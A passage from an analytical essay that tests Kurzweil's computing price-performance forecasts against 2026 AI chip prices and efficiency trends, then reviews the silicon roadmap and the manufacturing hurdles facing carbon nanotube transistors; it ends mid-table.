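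Electricity may limit growth sooner than money. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. If AI used 10 to 20 percent of data-centre electricity in 2025, as Forethought estimated, its use would grow by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. In Dean's projections, the power needed for a given amount of AI computing falls by about 19 percent a year. Together these rates would let AI computing grow a little less than twofold a year, well below the current rate. More efficient chips would directly ease this limit.

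The IEA also expects shortages of chip packaging and memory, which Dean had already identified as bottlenecks in 2025. Packaging connects a processor to the memory beside it, and AI chips use an expensive kind of memory made by stacking several DRAM chips. A nanotube transistor with a lower switching energy would ease the shortage of electricity, but it wouldn't make packaging or memory easier to obtain.

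After that, processor factories could become the constraint. Dean expected chip production growth to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Then a 1.35-fold yearly gain in efficiency would contribute more than the extra chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in AI computing will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

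Even so, the limits leave a lot of room. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that the world's chip factories are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That is ten million times the compute that Forethought assumed for GPT-6's training run.

The argument that AI forecasts don't need a successor to silicon is therefore strong for those that put transformative AI before about 2035 and much weaker for later ones. In the December 2025 post on the AI Futures model, Eli Lifland's median was mid-2032, but his 90th percentile was 2085. If AI takes that long, developers will have used up most of the easy growth in spending, and the speed of progress will depend much more on whether chips can still improve.

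### Could AI find the successor?

AI might shorten the wait for a new material. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals. AI also already contributes to chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit, and that Google would use the change in a forthcoming AI chip.

The first of these results improves a silicon chip, and the second is a list of materials that somebody still has to make and test. Simulation can narrow the choice of materials, but the hard part with nanotubes is making billions of good devices cheaply, and each attempt has to go through a real production line. Physical experiments can be slow even with AI in control, as with Oak Ridge's system for arranging molecules.

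Forecasters have been cautious about how much automated research will improve AI hardware. Dean expected it to raise the average efficiency of AI chips in 2027 to 2.4 times that of an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. Most of the difference would come from specialised designs. Lifland is more hopeful about the period after AI has automated its own research. He notes that hardware has longer lead times than software, but thinks a year might be enough for automated hardware research and production to make a substantial difference.

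The transistor took 14 years to go from first working device to replacing vacuum tubes in computers. Suppose a new material also took 14 years, with ten for research and four to build factories and get them working. If AI made the research 30 times faster, the research would take four months and the whole process a little over four years. Making the research 300 times faster would save only about another three and a half months. To shorten the process much further, AI would have to speed up construction and testing as well, perhaps with robots.

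If AI capable of such research arrived in 2030, a successor to silicon could be in production around 2035, ten years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The new material would be a product of advanced AI instead of a condition for it, much as Vinge's remark about automating chip design suggested.

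## Has computing kept to the projected curve, and how long can silicon continue?

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps, his estimate for one human brain, between 2020 and 2025. His own later figures show that it did not. In *AI escape velocity*, an early 2024 interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he put the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion cps per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10^14 cps for $1,000, about 1/77 of what he had expected.

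Inflation explains some of the gap. The newer chart uses 2023 dollars, and US prices rose by a little over half between 2005 and 2023. If the book meant 2005 dollars, the shortfall is closer to a factor of fifty.

Most of the rest comes from slower growth. Kurzweil reports a gain since 2005 equal to 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months. His 2001 formula implies nearly 18 over the same period, which would have made computing another twenty times cheaper. The formula also started about four times too high, giving 49 million cps per dollar for 2005, while his newer data imply about 12 million.

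Doubling every 16 months for 18 years is still very fast, and most critics of the 2005 book would not have predicted it. If that pace continued, $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in about 2031, six to eleven years later than he expected.

In June 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, and that computing was right on track to get there in 2029. He was describing a chart of calculations per second per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10^15 for $1,000. That is within the range of brain estimates in his 2005 book, but a tenth of the target he set there.

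### The same test with a 2026 chip

Nvidia's Rubin chip is now on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that large cloud companies pay $55,000 for each chip.

How many calculations that buys depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. The table shows the peak speeds that Nvidia lists for Rubin divided by its price, and the gain over the H100. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

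| Number format | Rubin, cps per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 | Gain over H100 in four years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 6.4 × 10^14 | 16 times | 11 times | 14 months |
| 8-bit | 3.2 × 10^14 | 31 times | 5.5 times | 20 months |
| 16-bit | 7.3 × 10^13 | 140 times | 2.5 times | 3 years |
| 32-bit | 2.4 × 10^12 | 4,200 times | 1.2 times | 15 years |

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the top row compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit speed for Rubin about 40 percent higher than the one used here. This "sparse" figure counts calculations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Rubin would still fall short of the projected curve by a factor of 11 at that higher speed.

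The same two chips support a doubling time of 14 months or 15 years, depending on the numerical precision. The 4-bit and 8-bit rows are the fairest to Kurzweil, because his figures count neural-network operations, and they also matter most to AI developers. But his formula gives about 10^17 cps for $1,000 in 2026, and Rubin's 4-bit figure is about 1/170 of that.

The 32-bit row understates the progress of computing as a whole, because Rubin's designers devoted few of its transistors to that format. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 blog post, cites a $270 AMD graphics card that does 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That works out to 7.9 × 10^13 cps for $1,000, more than thirty times Rubin's value. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also plots 32-bit performance, but cautions that AI training now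 mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic.

A chip also can't work on its own. A rack of 72 Rubin chips costs about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip, and counting that full cost halves every cps figure in the table. The price of the rest of the rack has risen faster than that of the chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* quotes Morgan Stanley estimates that the AI chips in a rack went from about $2.5 million in the previous generation to $4 million, while everything else went from roughly $1.5 million to $3.8 million.

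### Renting instead of buying

Most people who use AI chips rent them, and they get less computing per dollar than buyers do. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Four years of continuous use at the lower rate costs about $96,000. Buying the chip cost about $26,000 in 2025, so renting gives just over a quarter as much computing per dollar. Some of the difference pays for electricity, buildings and staff, which the purchase price leaves out.

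Chip rents have also risen since January 2026, by 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A dollar spent renting a B200 therefore bought less than half as much computing as at the start of the year. On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its rates for all three chips by 17 to 20 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

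According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, until late 2025 most of the industry expected rents for the H100 and H200 to fall considerably as better chips arrived, but demand grew faster than supply. Purchase prices may also rise. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, cites a report that Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 will cost about 17 percent more. That increase would cancel about five months of progress at recent rates of improvement.

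None of this means the chips got worse. But Kurzweil's forecast is about price-performance, so he can't leave out a shortage.

### How fast the curve is rising now

Epoch AI has the best current estimate of the trend in performance per dollar of purchase price. It adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to shorter numbers doesn't count as a gain in itself. Performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval from 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months (1.33 years) is just below that interval, and the 11 months in his formula is far below it.

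Three years is a short period for such an estimate because progress comes in jumps. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period, the trend looks slower. Epoch AI's overview puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found 2.1 years for AI chips.

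Part of a chip's price is profit. Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition cut that margin, price-performance would jump without any improvement in the technology, but that gain could happen only once.

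Profit margins don't affect energy efficiency, so it is a cleaner measure of the technology. Epoch AI's 2026 overview reports that leading chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year and that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency every 2.1 years, while a doubling every 2.7 years is only 29 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a doubling time of two years. The overview's example, a 2024 chip that does three times as much per watt as one from 2020, implies a doubling every 2.5 years. These figures support a doubling time of two to three years.

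All these figures are based on peak speeds, and software has been getting closer to reaching them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Useful work per unit of computing therefore rose by about 80 percent. Nvidia says a Rubin rack can run some models at a tenth of the cost of its 2024 predecessor, though this is the company's own figure for a favourable case.

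### Where the gains came from

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor does this in small pieces and uses much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data. AI chips have matrix units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. On Rubin, the general circuits do 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while the matrix units do 2,000 trillion, about 15 times as many, using a slightly shortened number format.

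Shorter number formats account for most of the remaining gain. The matrix units do twice as many operations in 16-bit format as in the shortened 32-bit format, more than four times as many in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and twice as many in 4-bit as in 8-bit. The fastest dense 4-bit mode does about 270 times as many operations as the general circuits on the same hardware, a gain of about eight doublings that didn't require better transistors.

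Chip designers can't shorten number formats this much again. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Epoch AI's overview says there is little or no room left to shrink the formats. Specialisation may offer more room for improvement. Nvidia projects that pairing Rubin with racks of a chip designed only for running models will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for very large models. But each step makes the hardware useful for fewer things, and a chip can't become much more specialised than a device for running one model.

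Chipmakers can keep making packages larger, but this raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar. Nvidia's Rubin joins two pieces of silicon, each about as big as a chipmaker can print, to several stacks of memory. Putting them close together lets data move between them faster and with less energy. It also makes the chip more expensive, which is part of the reason the price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 in 2016 to about $55,000.

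Stacked memory is a source of gains but also a growing problem. Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes per second from the memory in its package, so a task must do about 1,800 operations per byte to keep all its 4-bit units busy. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that memory size and speed doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Makers can keep adding layers, but memory is now in short supply. It accounts for about $2 million of the cost of a Rubin rack, up 435 percent from the previous generation, partly because each rack holds much more of it.

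The remaining source is better manufacturing. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the 36 percent yearly rise in 16-bit speed to growing transistor counts and specialised design. The industry repeated this manufacturing gain for decades, and future gains depend on how much further silicon can improve.

### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

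The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A new process that fits 1.2 times as many transistors on a wafer but makes the wafer 1.4 times as expensive raises the cost of each transistor by 17 percent. Chipmakers rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation, but Nvidia publishes transistor counts, which allow a rough estimate of what buyers pay per transistor.

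| Chip | Year | Transistors | Price | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | $5,700 | $373 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | $34,000 | $425 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | $55,000 | $164 |

These prices include memory, packaging and profit, so they are not manufacturing costs. But they do show that buyers paid slightly more per transistor in 2022 than in 2016. Over the same period, Epoch AI finds, computation per dollar rose 17-fold from the P100 to the H100. Nearly all of that gain came from using the transistors differently.

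From 2022 to 2026 the price per transistor fell 2.6-fold, almost exactly matching the gain in 16-bit performance per dollar. Performance per dollar rose more at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, and the extra gain came from design choices. Over the decade, the price per transistor fell about threefold after inflation, which is a halving every six years. The price buyers pay per transistor is still falling, but far more slowly than the price of computing.

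From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors on a single large piece of silicon doubled in about four years, instead of the two years Moore's law predicts. Rubin's total is still 4.2 times the H100's, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, because Rubin packages two of these pieces together where the H100 uses one.

A longer record also suggests a slowdown. In a comment on the *Super-Exponential* post, a former chip designer used a list of the best-value machines to time each hundredfold improvement in computing per dollar. The first, starting in 1997, took six years, the second nine and the third eleven, ending in 2023. The doubling time rose from 11 months to 16 and then to 20, which matches Epoch AI's current estimate. A handful of machines can't establish a precise trend, but under Kurzweil's formula these intervals should have been getting shorter.

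The post argues the opposite, that a new paradigm will return computing to Kurzweil's accelerating trend. It projected roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. Three years later, the best figure for Rubin (4-bit and sparse) is seven times the post's best figure for the H100. That is well above the gain of about 2.7 times expected from steady progress towards tenfold, but less than half the gain of about 19 times expected from steady progress towards a thousandfold.

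### The roadmap for silicon

Two changes to silicon chips are already reaching the market. The first is the gate-all-around transistor, whose channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets with the gate surrounding each one. This reduces leakage and lets the transistor shrink a little further. The second moves the power supply to the back of the wafer. Ordinary chips carry power and signals through the same layers of wiring above the transistors, where they compete for space. Bringing power in from below frees room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way, but this improvement can be made only once.

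The next design is the CFET, which stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair one above the other. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports that the industry's roadmap puts commercial use around 2032. The article is mostly about a laboratory version made from nanotubes, but it also covers recent silicon work by TSMC, Samsung and the research centre imec on isolating the two layers, connecting them, and building the upper one without overheating the lower. TrendForce judges that silicon CFETs have moved beyond proof of concept and towards manufacturing.

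Stacking the two transistors in a pair can at best halve the area they occupy, so CFETs offer at most one doubling of density. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will double three and a half times by 2032. The other two and a half doublings would have to come from cheaper production, better design or lower profit margins.

After that, the channel material may have to change. Silicon conducts badly when it is only a few atoms thick, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. Molybdenum disulfide and similar compounds naturally form sheets that are three atoms thick and smooth on both sides. They contain no carbon, so their success would support Kurzweil's general claim that something will succeed silicon, but not his prediction that it will be nanotubes.

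Until recently it was unclear whether transistors made from these sheets would still work when narrow enough for a dense chip. Cutting a sheet damages its edges, and this damage matters more in narrower channels. Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report, describes an experiment on this question by Stanford University and Chalmers University of Technology. The group made channels 25 nanometres wide from single layers of molybdenum disulfide, tungsten disulfide and tungsten diselenide. It etched the channel in several steps and left the sheet wider under the metal contacts, in a dog-bone shape, to hold the fragile material in place during manufacturing.

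All three materials performed about as well as in much wider transistors. The tungsten disulfide devices carried more than a hundred times the current density of earlier ones of their type. These results remove one serious doubt, but they don't show that anyone can make billions of such transistors alike. Eric Pop of Stanford, one of the researchers, said the materials are not ready to replace silicon tomorrow.

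Better transistors will also need better wires. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) says a chip the size of a postage stamp has about 100 kilometres of copper wiring. As copper wires get thinner, electrons hit the surfaces more often, and resistance rises. Pop's group made ribbons of niobium phosphide 5 to 6 nanometres wide, which carry much of their current along their surfaces and conduct better than copper at that size. This too is a laboratory result. Without a replacement for the thinnest copper wires, faster transistors would sit idle for more of the time while signals travel between them.

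### Was Kurzweil half right about three-dimensional computing?

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be both three-dimensional and molecular. He was clearly right that memory would become three-dimensional. Every leading AI chip depends on stacked memory, and a Rubin rack has about $1 million worth of flash storage, with memory cells stacked in many layers.

Kurzweil was much too early about processors. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes to be a common form of circuitry by 2019. In 2026 nearly all processors still have a single layer of silicon transistors. The first commercial design to stack the two transistors of a CMOS pair is about six years away, and it will have only two layers.

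Heat is the main reason to doubt that many more will follow soon. If a chip can shed about 100 watts per square centimetre, each of ten layers of busy transistors gets only a tenth of the power it would have alone. Memory tolerates this because most of its cells are idle at any moment, whereas a processor does its work by switching transistors. Another commenter on the *Super-Exponential* post made the same point, predicting that most transistors in a deeply stacked chip would be off most of the time.

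So stacked silicon vindicates perhaps a quarter of the prediction: the three-dimensional half, for memory. Even that quarter isn't what kept the curve rising, since most of the gains since 2016 came from matrix units and shorter numbers on flat silicon. Kurzweil deserves more credit for something he treated as a side issue. His other hardware predictions have had mixed results:

| Prediction | Expected by | Position in late 2026 |
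|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips raise price-performance up to a thousandfold | About 2020 | Largely right, with a 270-fold difference within Rubin itself |
| Most computing goes to massively parallel neural networks | 2019 | Late, but right about the direction |
| Moore's law ends | 2019 to 2022 | Too early for whole packages, closer for single pieces of silicon |
| $1,000 buys 10^17 cps | Early 2030s | About 2039 at the current pace, counting 4-bit operations |

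The last row matters most for the Singularity date. In the argument that AI Impacts reconstructed, the 2045 date also depends on $1,000 buying 10^26 cps. Reaching that from Rubin's 4-bit figure by 2045 would take 37 doublings in 19 years, or one every six months, which is much faster than in any period in the record.

### What failure would look like

The accelerating curve in the 2001 formula has already failed. Kurzweil's newer, straighter line, which doubles every 16 months, can still be tested. Extended from his 2023 figure, it requires about 3 × 10^15 cps for $1,000 by the end of 2029. That is nearly five times what Rubin offers in 4-bit format and nine times what it offers in 8-bit. At the current rate reported by Epoch AI, chips would improve only 3.3-fold in the three years to the end of 2029. If AI developers can't use numbers shorter than 4 bits, the whole gain has to come from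 the hardware.

Silicon could miss that target and still be improving quickly. A better sign that silicon is reaching its limits would be price-performance taking more than three years to double, measured in the same number format across at least two generations of chips. A single flat year is weak evidence, since price-performance barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024 and then rose sharply.

Prices alone can't distinguish a shortage from a technical limit. If prices rise while each new generation still uses much less energy per operation, as in 2026, the cause is probably demand, and new factories can relieve the shortage. If energy per operation, measured in the same number format, stops falling, only a better switch or a different way of computing would restore the trend.

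## Can carbon nanotube transistors be made well enough?

Engineers have made single nanotube transistors that outperform silicon ones, and they have made a working processor out of nanotubes, but they have not yet made a processor out of nanotube transistors that outperform silicon ones. Most of the disagreement about nanotubes is about how hard that will be.

### Why engineers want nanotubes

Vibrating atoms in silicon can scatter an electron in any direction. In a nanotube, an electron can only move forwards or backwards, and Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that most vibrations carry too little momentum to reverse its direction. Electrons therefore cross a short channel almost without scattering, which engineers call near-ballistic transport.

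In a very small transistor, what matters most is how fast charges enter the channel from the source. Cao (2021), in *Carbon nanotube transistor technology for More-Moore scaling*, reports measured speeds of 300 to 400 kilometres per second for nanotube transistors with gates 10 to 15 nanometres long. That is more than three times the speed in silicon. The current that a transistor carries when it is on, per unit of width, is roughly

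I = C (V − V_T) v

where C is the capacitance of the gate per unit area, V the supply voltage, V_T the threshold voltage and v the speed at which charges enter.

The threshold voltage has to stay at about 0.3 volts, because a transistor with a lower one leaks too much. If a designer cuts the supply from 0.9 to 0.5 volts, the difference between supply and threshold (V − V_T) falls from 0.6 to 0.2 volts, and the channel holds only a third as much charge. This would slow a silicon chip, but in a nanotube the charges move three times as fast, which makes up for the loss. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so it would fall by about 69 percent if the capacitance stayed the same. Nanotubes could therefore let designers resume the voltage reductions that ended in the mid-2000s.

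The second attraction is thinness. A thin channel keeps the gate in control by limiting how far the drain's electric field reaches into it. Cao gives that distance as

λ = √(ε_ch t_ch t_ox / (N ε_ox))

Here t_ch and t_ox are the thicknesses of the channel and of the insulator under the gate, ε_ch and ε_ox measure how the two materials respond to an electric field, and N is the number of sides that the gate covers. The gate should be at least six times as long as λ. For a silicon fin 6 nanometres thick, with a gate on three sides and the equivalent of 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide as the insulator, λ is about 2.4 nanometres, so the gate needs to be about 15 nanometres long. With a channel 1 nanometre thick and everything else the same, a 6-nanometre gate would be long enough.

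A carbon nanotube is naturally about a nanometre wide, but silicon thinner than about 5 nanometres conducts much worse, and tiny differences in its thickness change the voltage at which the transistor turns on. In experiments with 10-nanometre gates, nanotube transistors needed as little as 70 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, close to the 60-millivolt minimum, while the best silicon ones needed 90 to 120.

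The third attraction is that nanotubes can be added to a chip at low temperatures. Making silicon transistors requires more than 1,000 °C at one stage, which would melt any circuits already underneath. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three-dimensional* (2017) describes a process that grows the tubes elsewhere and transfers them to the chip at 200 °C. Manufacturers could therefore build nanotube layers on top of finished silicon circuits.

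Engineers often compare switches by their energy-delay product, the energy used in switching multiplied by the time it takes. Franklin, Hersam and Wong, in *Carbon nanotube transistors*, cite a projection that nanotubes could improve on silicon's energy-delay product by up to sevenfold at the 2-nanometre generation. In Cao's model of an IBM processor, nanotubes give more than twice the speed of slightly older silicon for less than half the energy, which is more than a fourfold improvement. Both figures come from simulations that assume well-made nanotubes.

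### Removing the metallic tubes

About a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch are metallic. A metallic tube conducts at any gate voltage, so a transistor that contains one never turns off properly. If a fraction m of the tubes is metallic, the chance that a transistor with k tubes contains at least one is

1 − (1 − m)^k

By Franklin and colleagues' estimate, a modern logic transistor is 20 to 40 nanometres wide and would have room for only five to ten tubes. With ten tubes per transistor, a chip with a billion transistors would have this many faulty ones:

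| Share of tubes that are semiconducting | Transistors with a metallic tube |
|---|---|
| 67% (as grown) | about 983 million |
| 99.9% | 10 million |
| 99.99% | 1 million |
| 99.9999% | 10,000 |
| 99.999999% | 100 |
| 99.99999999% | 1 |

One remedy is to burn out the metallic tubes. A voltage on the gate turns off the semiconducting tubes, and a strong current then overheats the tubes that still conduct. IBM used this method in 2001 to make the arrays of transistors that so impressed Kurzweil. On a large chip, though, this method adds manufacturing steps and needs temporary wiring to every transistor.

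Chemists can also sort the tubes before they reach the chip. Some polymers wrap mainly around semiconducting tubes and keep them suspended in a liquid while the rest sink. By 2019 anyone could buy tubes that were 99.99 percent semiconducting, and researchers at Peking University have since reported 99.9999 percent. Optical tests stop detecting metallic tubes at a purity somewhere between 99 and 99.9 percent, so to verify higher purities researchers have to build transistors and test them one at a time. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one tube in a billion is metallic, they would need to test about three billion without finding a metallic one.

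Hills, Lau and colleagues (2019), in *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors*, found a way to tolerate the impurities. Their analysis showed that a purity of 99.999 percent would keep the loss in energy-delay product from leakage to 5 percent. Noise was a worse problem, because a metallic tube can keep a logic gate's output from reaching its full high or low voltage, and the next gate may then misread it. Preventing this in a circuit with a million gates would normally take a purity of 99.999999 percent.

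Some pairs of logic gates tolerate a poor signal much better than others. Hills and colleagues measured 2,000 transistors and calculated how a million pairs of logic gates made from them would behave. More than 99.99 percent of pairs had some safety margin when a NAND gate fed another NAND gate, but only about 97 percent did when a NAND gate fed a NOR gate. Their design software therefore avoids the vulnerable pairings, which lowers the required nanotube purity to 99.99 percent but results in up to 10 percent more energy use, 10 percent more delay and 20 percent more area.

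This solution gets weaker as chips get bigger. At 99.99 percent purity, it gives a circuit with a million logic gates a 99 percent chance of having no pair of gates with too little margin. At four transistors per gate, a chip with a billion transistors has 250 million gates, equivalent to 250 of these circuits. The chance that all of them pass is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, so a nanotube chip of that size would need purer tubes, spare circuits or both.

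### Alignment, contacts and matched pairs

Franklin and colleagues list targets for a high-performance nanotube transistor. The best results for three of them, from their review and Cao's, come close:

| | Target | Best reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes side by side | More than 200 per micrometre, evenly spaced | 100 to 200 per micrometre across a wafer |
| Resistance of a contact under 10 nanometres long | Below 50 ohm-micrometres | About 33, if the best single contacts could be packed 200 to a micrometre |
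| Gate voltage per tenfold change in current | Below 70 millivolts | About 70 with a 10-nanometre gate |

Nobody has reached all these targets in the same device, which Franklin and colleagues call one of the foremost challenges.

Density matters because one tube carries only about 10 microamps. A transistor with too few tubes carries too little current, but tubes that touch or bundle partly shield one another from the gate. The most productive method floats tubes on a liquid, where they line up, and then deposits them on the wafer. Researchers have also used DNA as a template to space tubes about 10 nanometres apart, but only over small areas. The polymer left over from sorting must also be removed because it interferes with the contacts.

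When metal lies on top of a tube, shortening the contact raises its resistance because current has less area to pass through. Cao's group, then at IBM, avoided this by bonding metal to the open ends of the tube. Each tube's two contacts then had a combined resistance of about 36,000 ohms, however short they were. The best contacts with metal on top, 10 nanometres long, have since reached 13,000 ohms. But for both kinds, resistance varies more than tenfold from one tube to another, and Cao considers this variation the biggest problem with contacts.

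CMOS also needs matched n-type and p-type transistors. Nanotubes exposed to air become p-type, because oxygen on the tube and at the contacts favours conduction by holes. Early n-type transistors used metals or chemicals that reacted with air or that chip factories prohibit. Hills and colleagues made n-type transistors with titanium contacts and a hafnium oxide coating, and adjusted the oxide's composition to set how many electrons it supplied. Their p-type transistors had platinum contacts and a silicon oxide coating. All 10,400 NOR gates on one test chip worked, counting a gate as working if its output swung through at least 70 percent of the supply voltage.

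All 10,400 gates worked, which is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be about one in 3,500. At that rate, 250 million logic gates would include more than 70,000 bad ones.

The transistors must also keep working for years. In *A Manufacturing Methodology for Carbon Nanotube-based Digital Systems*, Lau (2022) reports stress tests in a commercial facility, where a silicon nitride coating reduced the drift in n-type devices. Lau concludes that they can be about as reliable as commercial silicon. Bharadwaj and colleagues still count such drift among the main barriers to selling nanotube chips.

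### Why small transistors vary more

Flaws are harder to detect in large nanotube transistors because each transistor averages over many tubes. The MIT processor that Hills and colleagues built has more than 10 million tubes in 14,702 transistors, or nearly 700 each. If tubes landed at random, the number in each transistor would typically vary by about 4 percent. With an average of only ten tubes per transistor, the number would vary by about 32 percent, and about 45,000 of every billion transistors would have no tube at all.

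Spacing the tubes evenly would solve most of that. But the tubes also differ in diameter, which changes their band gap and therefore how much current they leak. Stray charges nearby also affect a thin tube more than a thick piece of silicon. Success with large transistors is therefore weak evidence that small ones, which are the reason for wanting nanotubes, will be uniform enough.

### From one tube to a processor

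The first nanotube transistors, made in 1998, were each a tube draped over metal electrodes. Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford University built the first nanotube computer 15 years later, in 2013, using 178 transistors, all p-type. It ran at 1 kilohertz and had a single instruction that operated on one bit at a time, which is enough for any calculation given enough memory and time. According to MIT Technology Review's *The First Carbon Nanotube Computer* (2013), it could count and sort numbers and switch between the two tasks. Aaron Franklin, then at IBM, thought it fair to compare the machine with Intel's first microprocessor, although that had about 13 times as many transistors.

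The group's next chip, in 2017, had more than two million nanotube transistors in a stack of layers. About a million in the top layer acted as gas sensors. Below them were a million memory cells, then another layer of nanotube transistors that classified the readings, and ordinary silicon at the bottom. The chip could tell apart nitrogen and the vapours of lemon juice, vinegar, rubbing alcohol and beer. Each transistor was at least a micrometre long, and the tubes were sparse, at about 10 per micrometre.

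Shulaker had moved to MIT by the time of the 2019 processor. Its 14,702 transistors include both types. It runs standard 32-bit instructions on 16-bit data, and its first program printed a greeting. The group designed it with commercial software and made it in more than 100 steps that a silicon factory could carry out. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* compares its 1.5-micrometre features with those of Intel's 80386 from 1985. But the Intel chip had about 275,000 transistors and ran at up to 16 megahertz. The nanotube processor ran at 10 kilohertz, according to Tom's Hardware's *MIT Engineers Build 15,000-Transistor Carbon Nanotube RISC-V Chip*. It needed 1.8 volts, while the case for nanotubes depends on chips that run at about 0.5 volts.

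Later circuits have been smaller but more specialised. Peking University's *China makes breakthrough in next-generation carbon nanotube chips* (2024) announced the first nanotube tensor processor, a chip for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. It has 3,000 transistors and works with two-bit numbers.

In July 2026 another Peking University group, led by Xuelei Liang, reported the first logic circuits with an n-type nanotube transistor stacked on a p-type one, the CFET arrangement that silicon makers are also pursuing. TrendForce reports that the two transistors had the same footprint and closely matched currents, and that the group's inverter worked at supply voltages from 0.2 to 1.0 volts. The group also made a four-transistor memory cell and a five-stage ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that engineers use to test speed. These results are progress on matching the two types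 of transistor and running them at low voltage, but each circuit has only a handful of transistors.

### Record devices and ordinary chips

The headline comparisons with silicon nearly all come from single transistors. In 2016 researchers at the University of Wisconsin reported arrays of about 50 nanotubes per micrometre that carried 1.9 times as much current as comparable silicon transistors. A year later Cao's group at IBM made a transistor 40 nanometres across, including its contacts. Physics Today reported that it took up less than half the space of the smallest silicon transistors and conducted twice the current at about half the gate voltage. In 2023 a group at Peking University packed aligned-array transistors as closely as those in silicon's 10-nanometre generation and reported that they outperformed silicon.

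The IBM comparison depends on an assumption about how closely tubes are spaced. The device had one tube, and Cao converts its current into a figure per micrometre by assuming that others lie beside it. If the tubes were 2 nanometres apart, the transistor would carry twice as much current as silicon. If they were 5 nanometres apart, it would carry about the same, though still at a lower voltage. The best wafers have tubes 5 to 10 nanometres apart.

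Speed records also need careful interpretation. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate that a perfect nanotube transistor with a 10-nanometre channel could amplify signals at up to 6.4 terahertz, above the terahertz limit that Kurzweil quoted. In real devices, stray capacitance from the gate, contacts and wiring reduces this to tens or hundreds of gigahertz. Simple nanotube circuits have switched at more than 5 gigahertz. A processor has to send signals through long chains of logic gates, up to 86 in the MIT chip, and the slowest chain limits its clock speed.

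The MIT chip is still the best demonstration of general-purpose nanotube computing, in Bharadwaj and colleagues' judgement. Compared with current silicon, it looks like this:

| | MIT nanotube processor | Current silicon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
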